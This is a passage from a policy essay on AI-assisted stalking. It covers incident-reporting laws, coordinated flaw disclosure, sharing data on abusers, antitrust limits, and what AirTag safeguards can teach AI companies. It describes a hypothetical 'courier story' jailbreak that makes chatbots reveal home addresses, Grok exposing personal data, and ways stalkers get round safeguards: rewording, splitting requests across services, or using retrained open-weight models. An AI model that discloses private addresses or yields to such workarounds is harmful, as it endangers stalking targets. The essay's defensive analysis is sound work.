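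A stalker's use of a working chatbot could only fall under the second. But a catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed eight people and injured about 25 others, would not have met the casualty threshold.

Lowering the threshold to one victim would not be enough, because the model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight. A case where a man asks a chatbot for an address and then drives there himself meets none of these conditions. New York's law would probably exclude the case too, since it aligns key definitions with California's.

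The EU's definition of a serious incident is much broader. It includes the death of one person, serious harm to one person's health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If a stalker used a powerful general-purpose model to find and injure someone, the developer might have to report it. The definition also covers harm an AI system causes indirectly, but it refers to an "incident or malfunctioning" of the system, and a company could argue that a chatbot answering a question normally is neither. The developer would also have to learn that its model was involved. If the stalker was still searching for the victim, there might be no harm to report yet.

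The separate rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed, are less likely to help stalking victims even once they apply. They cover uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing, but normally not private use of a general chatbot.

Requiring companies to report every stalking case under these laws would be a mistake. An emergency office that prepares for mass casualties is a poor place to report a threat to one person, and the Forum reasonably warns that broad definitions could cause serious incidents to be overlooked among less urgent ones. Its members would have to do the reporting, so they also have an interest in keeping the definitions narrow. It would be better for companies to report the number of stalking cases to a regulator at regular intervals and send urgent cases to the police.

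### Flaws that outsiders find

Researchers and users can find weaknesses that a company has missed, but they may not know where to report them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a shared system for reporting such flaws, based on how software companies handle security bugs. Its definition of a flaw includes behaviour that could harm the public as well as security holes.

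Suppose a tester discovers that the courier story makes a chatbot reveal home addresses. Under the proposal:

1. The tester fills in a standard report that describes the flaw, the systems affected and how to reproduce it, and follows agreed rules for careful testing.
2. The company accepts the report through a disclosure programme with a broad scope, and promises not to punish or sue people who test in good faith.
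3. A coordination centre passes the report to other developers whose models may have the same flaw, and to anyone else who needs to act.

The third step would make the most difference to stalking targets. If the tester tells only one company, the courier story may still work on other companies' systems. A central body could also keep the details private while companies fix the problem. But it would need staff to check reports and decide which companies should receive them, because a full description of an unfixed flaw also shows people how to exploit it.

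The companies and their partners have adopted parts of this. Several AI developers pay outsiders for jailbreaks, although the best-known programmes concentrate on biological weapons. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, published a standard promise that companies can use to protect good-faith AI research. California has a public reporting channel, but it covers only critical safety incidents. No coordination centre appears to serve all the main AI developers. The Forum already shares jailbreaks among its members, so it would be an obvious candidate if it accepted reports from outsiders and worked with companies such as xAI.

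### Privacy, secrets and mistaken bans

A false accusation does more damage if companies copy each other's bans. Suppose 10 million people use the same five chatbots, and each company wrongly bans 1 in 10,000 of them. If the mistakes are independent, almost nobody loses all five accounts, but about 5,000 people would if every company automatically copied the others' bans. A woman who asks about her violent ex-partner's movements for her own safety could be one of them.

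Lantern's rule that a signal is only a reason to investigate would avoid most of this. The 5,000 people have 20,000 accounts with the other four companies. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 5% of the tips, they would close about 1,000 of those accounts. The companies would also have to share corrections. According to Jane Doe's lawsuit, OpenAI closed her ex-boyfriend's account one day and restored it the next, so another company that acted on the first decision would have needed to hear about the second.

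The US Stored Communications Act is less strict about account records than about the contents of messages. The services it covers may share account records with a private company, but usually not with the government without legal process or an emergency. If the Act applies to chatbots, an AI company could find it easier to share a suspected stalker's email address with a rival than with the police.

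In the EU, a company needs a lawful basis to share personal data, and preventing abuse may count as one. But the law is stricter about data on criminal offences, which could include a list of suspected stalkers. Companies could reduce the risk by sharing only the details needed to find a matching account, deleting any that produce no match, and leaving out what the user said about the target.

To explain how it caught someone, a company may also have to reveal commercial secrets, such as how its detection works or which customer was involved. The Forum says its legal and technical systems protect intellectual property, but a company may still hesitate to tell rivals about a weakness they could use in a sales pitch. Receiving a warning can also create legal risk, because a company that ignores a tip about a dangerous user will find it harder to tell a court later that it could not have known.

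### Competition law

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Lawfare explains that courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, but weigh the effects of most others. Sharing a jailbreak so that other companies can block it should usually be easy to defend. A promise by all the large AI companies to refuse the same customers would be riskier, because a court might see it as a boycott.

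Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even useful cooperation. That fear may already have had some effect. Lawfare notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they focused on publicly available models, possibly because sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. But the companies could also have wanted to keep their unreleased models secret.

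A lawsuit in September 2026 made the risk more visible. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four subscribers accused the companies of agreeing to slow AI development, which the subscribers say would make subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that the other companies' leaders publicly agreed with an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei on the day he published it. The suit concerns the pace of development, so even if the subscribers win, sharing reports of misuse would not become illegal. The suit may still make company lawyers more cautious about any meeting between rivals.

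In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of competition experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but thought guidance from regulators would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The Chamber did not ask about sharing misuse reports. Sharing them restricts competition much less than a joint slowdown would, so the experts' objections to an exemption apply less strongly to it.

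Regulators have given companies little recent guidance. When the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for public comments on new guidelines, the Justice Department acknowledged that withdrawing the old ones in 2024 had left businesses with no guidelines on working with competitors. *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, another Wiley alert, reports that state officials oppose fixed safe harbours for sharing information and want to examine each arrangement as a whole.

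In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because this information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The same reasoning should apply when AI companies share a description of a stalker's method. It is less certain to apply when they share his name and email address, because other companies might use those to refuse him as a customer.

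Several of the Chamber's experts suggested that companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. AI companies could ask about a scheme in which they share only evidence of serious misuse, not prices or product plans, and each company decides for itself what to do about the user. A favourable letter would not stop private lawsuits, but it would give the companies' lawyers one less reason to oppose sharing.

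## Which lessons from trackers carry over to AI?

The most useful safeguard against tracker stalking, an alert on the target's own phone, has no direct equivalent in AI. The phone can detect a tracker, but when someone uses a hosted AI system to look for a former partner, that partner usually has nothing to detect. The company hosting the system can read the conversation, however, so its most useful safeguard is to check what customers ask for. Apple gave up a comparable check on its trackers when it encrypted their location reports, because it cannot see where the devices go.

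Users have less privacy when AI companies can read their requests. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems in use, compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance and finds that it is unresolved how much of this monitoring privacy law allows. No study appears to have tested safeguards for trackers and AI side by side, so applying lessons from one to the other relies on inference.

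### One search, two technologies

Suppose a man wants to find a former partner who has moved to a secret address. He might hide a tracker in her bag when they meet to hand over their children. Or he might use a personal AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks such as searching the web. The table assumes one company runs both the agent and its model.

| Step | Who could notice | Who could act | Cost of a false alarm |
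|---|---|---|---|
| He buys a tracker | The shop, which sees an ordinary sale | The shop | It turns away an innocent customer |
| He opens an agent account | The AI company, which sees an ordinary subscriber | The AI company | It turns away an innocent customer |
| He hides the tracker | The target, if she finds it | The target | She searches her bag for nothing |
| He asks the agent to find her | The AI company | The AI company, by refusing | A woman checking whether a violent ex lives nearby gets no answer |
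| The tracker reports her position | Her phone | The target, and the police if she calls them | She gets a scare, and may ignore the next alert |
| The agent searches the web | The AI company; websites see a visit but not its purpose | The AI company, by stopping the agent | An innocent user loses work, and a stranger may read private messages |
| He turns up at her door | The target | The target and the police | Police confront an innocent visitor |

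The AI company can step in before the agent has found anything, while a target's phone can detect a tag only after the man has hidden it. But he may run the agent's software on his own computer and use only the company's hosted model. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the company then sees only what the software sends to the model, not what the agent does elsewhere. The people the agent affects see its actions but not the account behind them, so neither they nor the company can link the actions to the account without the other's help.

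Chocron and colleagues mostly discuss agents that spam people, run scams or break into systems, which are harms that somebody notices. When an agent searches for someone's address, the target may notice nothing. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests collecting incident reports from people who deal with other people's agents. These reports could help if the agent wrote to the target's cousin, but not if it only read websites.

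In a recent Florida case, OpenAI had evidence that the target could not see. *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese article that relays USA Today, reports that a 25-year-old man began confiding in ChatGPT in March 2026 about a breakup. His messages turned into threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May, federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his ChatGPT messages, and officers checked that she was safe. She had saved screenshots of the harassing messages he sent her, but she could not see what he had typed into ChatGPT. He pleaded guilty in August, as *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) also reports. He received eight years' probation and no prison sentence.

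The case shows that a report from an AI company can reach the police in time to protect someone. But this man described his plans outright, which made them much easier to recognize than a request for an address. It's also unclear how quickly OpenAI acted. By the time the sheriff's office received the messages, he was threatening her family too.

How sure a company should be before it acts depends on how the harm of a false alarm compares with the harm that acting would prevent. If *p* is the probability that a suspicion is right, *B* the harm that acting would prevent and *C* the harm of a false alarm, acting is worthwhile when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*. Suppose that acting on a true case prevents 1,000 units of harm, a needless phone alert causes one unit and a mistaken police visit causes 100. The phone should give an alert if more than about 1 in 1,000 suspicions is right, but the AI company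 should call the police only if more than 1 in 11 is.

These values are invented, but they suggest that an AI company should base how severe its response is on how strong its evidence is. Refusing one search requires much less certainty than reporting a user. Delano and colleagues propose a similar approach for trackers, in which a confidence score would produce a mild notice when the evidence is weak and a more urgent warning when it is strong.

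### Consult likely victims before release

Domestic violence specialists had identified major weaknesses in the AirTag's safeguards before it went on sale. According to a later internal Apple document, the company should have consulted domestic violence organizations. An AI developer could ask survivors and their advocates to test an agent before releasing it.

They might recognize dangers that engineers would miss. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) describes a hypothetical woman whose partner demands to see her location at all times. She asks a chatbot to write him a message that apologizes for refusing and promises to keep her location on. A filter that looks for stalkers probably wouldn't flag this request, because she is writing about her own phone.

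Survivors' questions can also reveal weaknesses in existing models. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) used 193 questions from earlier research and online forums to test four chatbots, two of them built for abuse survivors. They judged that 54 of the questions could have come from abusers, and the chatbots did not consistently refuse these. The two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are now old, so newer ones may do better.

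The AirTag has one main function, so Apple could easily have worked out whom to consult. A general-purpose model could contribute to thousands of harms, and its developer can't consult everyone each time it releases a new version. The developer could instead consult people when it adds a feature that changes what a stalker can do, such as web search or access to a user's contacts, and reuse their test questions on later versions. None of these studies tested that approach, but with this change the lesson seems to carry over well.

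### Protect people who are not customers

Android users waited more than two years for their phones to alert them automatically to AirTags. When someone uses an AI agent to try to find a person, that person may likewise have no account with the company that runs the agent.

Researchers have started to study how AI can harm people other than its user. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) examines whether an agent will help its user manipulate another person. Studies of AI companions, the paper notes, focus on whether the system encourages its own user to become attached. The paper's question is closer to the stalking problem, where a polite and helpful answer to the customer can endanger someone else.

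An AI company can't warn a person it can't identify. It could let people register their names and notify them when someone searches for them, but the register would reveal who is hiding, and an abuser could sign up in his former partner's name. Reading every conversation more closely would help, but it would reduce users' privacy. For trackers, Delano and colleagues say companies should give equal consideration to owners' privacy and targets' security, and the same principle seems right for AI.

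AI companies therefore also have a duty to protect outsiders, but they can't fulfil it with an equivalent of the tracking alert. A better protection would work without the target doing anything. For example, a model could refuse by default to look up a private person's home address. Gerhardt and Fassl argue that tracker safeguards leave too much of the burden on potential victims, and a default refusal would avoid that. It would also frustrate some people with good reasons to find someone, but many of them could use a court or a tracing service that contacts the person first.

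Such refusals are possible, since three of Grok's competitors declined in Futurism's test. EPIC, a privacy group, reports in *Dear Chatbots, Don't Fuel Data Broker-Driven Doxxing* that it asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for someone's home address and that they refused "at least immediately". One general question is a weak test, since someone looking for a former partner would probably keep trying.

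### Test warnings on the people who will receive them

In the German experiment, many people who were not expecting a tracking alert ignored it. AI companies do not routinely warn targets, but they can still test how their chatbots respond when survivors ask for advice about abuse. A poor answer can put survivors in danger, just as a badly worded alert can.

Prakash and colleagues had experts judge the chatbots' answers and then asked 114 survivors to rate a sample. The experts found that 60% of answers left out critical safety warnings. Survivors said 72 times that they feared following the advice would make the abuse worse. One pointed out that getting her own phone plan could start an argument about why she wanted it. Survivors complained 71 times that answers were overwhelming, including one that was 692 words long.

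Survivors found the answers that experts considered perfect no easier to follow than other answers. Only 22 answers were considered perfect, which is too few to show that experts and survivors generally disagree, but enough to suggest that a company shouldn't rely on experts alone. The survivors were also rating advice on other people's problems, so their ratings might not match what they would do in real danger.

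The lesson about testing warnings carries over to AI almost unchanged, except that a company would have to start with survivors who are now safe, because testing on people who are currently in danger could harm them. The lesson also applies to reports that companies send to the police. The Florida sheriff's office received the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies, and an officer still recognized signs of rehearsal and planning. An AI company could give officers sample reports in different formats and check which ones help them tell a serious threat from angry talk.

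### Agree on shared signals before stalkers exploit the gaps

Apple and Google agreed on a shared tracker signal only after AirTags had been on sale for two years, and Tile still did not use it in 2025. Gaps between AI companies' safeguards are even easier to exploit, because someone refused by one chatbot can try another within minutes, often for free.

However, a tracker broadcasts in a fixed format that any phone can learn to recognize, while requests to find someone vary. AI companies also build their safeguards in different ways. *Beyond Training* compares the filters at four of them:

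- Amazon sells a filter that its customers can configure.
- Anthropic enforces its rules on its own servers.
- OpenAI offers developers a free checking tool that they run separately.
- Google lets customers choose how strictly to filter several kinds of content.

A rule written for one AI system might not work for others. Apple and Google together control nearly all smartphones, but no two AI companies have comparable control over chatbots.

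Shared signals are therefore a poor model for responding to AI-assisted stalking, but a shared minimum standard could work. Companies could agree that no hosted assistant will piece together a private person's home address on request, and each could choose how to meet that standard. They could also publish their results on a common test. By contrast, Apple and Google wrote detailed rules for trackers but set no deadline for phones to warn their users.

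### Measure harm as well as features

Researchers have tested whether tracking alerts arrive, but nobody has shown whether they reduce stalking. AI companies risk making the same mistake if they publish only refusal rates, because a stalker who is refused a victim's address may find it elsewhere.

A count of AI incidents, like a count of AirTag stalking reports, does not by itself show how dangerous each use is. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the count depends on how much people use a system, how often each use causes harm, and how much of that harm anyone reports. These factors multiply, so if use doubles and the share of harm reported rises by half, the count triples even though each use is no more dangerous than before.

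Individual entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) is one entry in an incident monitor, but it covers addresses, phone numbers and emails of several people. Mengesha and colleagues searched another database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases because a few summarized many conversations.

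Self-driving cars are an exception, because their makers have to report incidents and researchers can compare the number with the distance driven (Chen, Chhun and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). For stalking, Mengesha and colleagues' method would require a question such as "Among people who have left an abusive partner, how many did that partner locate with AI's help each year?" Analysts using the method should not give an estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, and the range for this question probably would.

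The lesson still holds, but it is harder to follow for AI than for trackers because most targets can't tell whether a chatbot was involved. When police lawfully search a stalking suspect's devices, they could record whether he used a chatbot to look for the victim. AI companies could publish how many requests they receive to find private individuals, and how many they refuse. Together, these figures would be a better start than a list of news stories, though neither would measure all the harm.

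### Plan for workarounds

Stalkers can get around tracker safeguards by silencing the tag, turning off the target's alerts or buying a GPS device. They can get around AI safeguards too, by rewording a request, splitting it across several services or using an open-weight model. *Beyond Training* rates output filters as ready to deploy against ordinary users but inadequate against a moderately capable person who retrains the model.

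The AirTag's history suggests that stopping amateurs is worthwhile even if determined people will succeed anyway, because making tracking easier probably drew amateurs in. Most people who would stalk a former partner will probably never retrain an AI model, so a company should first deal with simple workarounds, such as rewording a refused request.

Companies also need to check that their safeguards keep working. Delano and colleagues suggest that a tag could monitor its speaker's electrical impedance to detect tampering, although a stalker holding the tag may still be able to bypass this check. An AI company could repeat its stalking tests regularly, especially after an update.

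People can misuse the safeguards themselves. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could submit false reports to distract regulators, and that agents may become good at writing convincing ones. Planning for workarounds is probably the lesson that applies most directly to AI, because a stalker can try a new prompt much more easily than a new device.

### Repairing hosted and open-weight models

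An AI company can change a hosted model's filters for all users within hours of learning about a problem. Apple could change when the AirTags it had already sold made a sound by updating their software. But it couldn't install better speakers in them or repair AirTags that someone had silenced.

A quick fix doesn't help if the company is slow to notice the problem, and no update can take back an address that an agent has already found. A developer may also have to work with the company that provides its model to customers. *Beyond Training* reports that Google's cloud service adds its own check for child abuse images to Anthropic's models. For some advanced models, the service also keeps requests and answers for 60 days, whatever the developer's own rules. These records could help police investigate a stalker, but they also preserve more of innocent users' private conversations.

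An open-weight model is more like hardware already in circulation. Its developer can release a safer version, but can't make anyone install it or delete the old one. In some ways the model is harder to control than an AirTag, which needs Apple's network to report its location. A downloaded model runs without the developer's servers, and people can copy it for almost nothing. A GPS tracker with no alerts is a closer comparison, because safeguards on other companies' products don't prevent the misuse of either.

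Still, an agent that uses an open-weight model has to find the address somewhere. EPIC names data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, as one source of addresses for chatbots. If brokers removed a person's address, it would be harder to find, whether with any model or by hand. This may be the most practical protection against agents that no AI company can monitor. But EPIC doubts that AI companies will support limits on scraping public records, because those companies collect so much data themselves.

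### What other industries can teach

Aviation has been the most common model for learning from AI failures. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database, which follows aviation's practice of recording failures so that companies don't repeat them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on medicine and cybersecurity as well as aviation. According to the report, US aviation reporting systems offer limited immunity from enforcement, which encourages people to report safety problems voluntarily.

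Medical regulators have stronger powers. In the United States, makers and importers of medical devices must report problems, and the regulator can require safety studies of high-risk devices after approval, as *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) describes. A similar power to require studies of AI agents could be useful, since companies would have to look for harm instead of waiting for complaints.

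These comparisons warrant caution. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that AI incident databases cover many industries and lack the specialist investigators who examine aviation accidents. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes clinical trials and aviation as useful but imperfect models, because AI changes quickly and people disagree more about what to measure. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that nuclear comparisons dominate proposals on catastrophic risks and international security. Nuclear comparisons offer little guidance on stalking, which involves cheap, widely available tools and one victim at a time.

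Stalking differs from aviation and medicine in two other ways, though both are inferences not drawn in these works. A patient usually knows which device they have, and an airline knows when one of its planes has crashed. But the target of an AI-assisted search may not know that anyone used AI, and the company may not know that the AI's answer led to harm. Unlike side effects, stalkers may also change their methods when a safeguard stops them.

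Cybersecurity is a better comparison in that respect, because defenders expect attackers to adapt. But security teams often assume the attacker is an outsider, while a former partner may know the target's passwords, relatives and routines. Abuse-resistant design, which starts from the relationship between a particular attacker and target, fits stalking more closely. The attacker and target profiles that Delano and colleagues wrote for trackers could be a good starting point for AI companies, but the companies would need to add a profile of a target who has no device or signal to detect.
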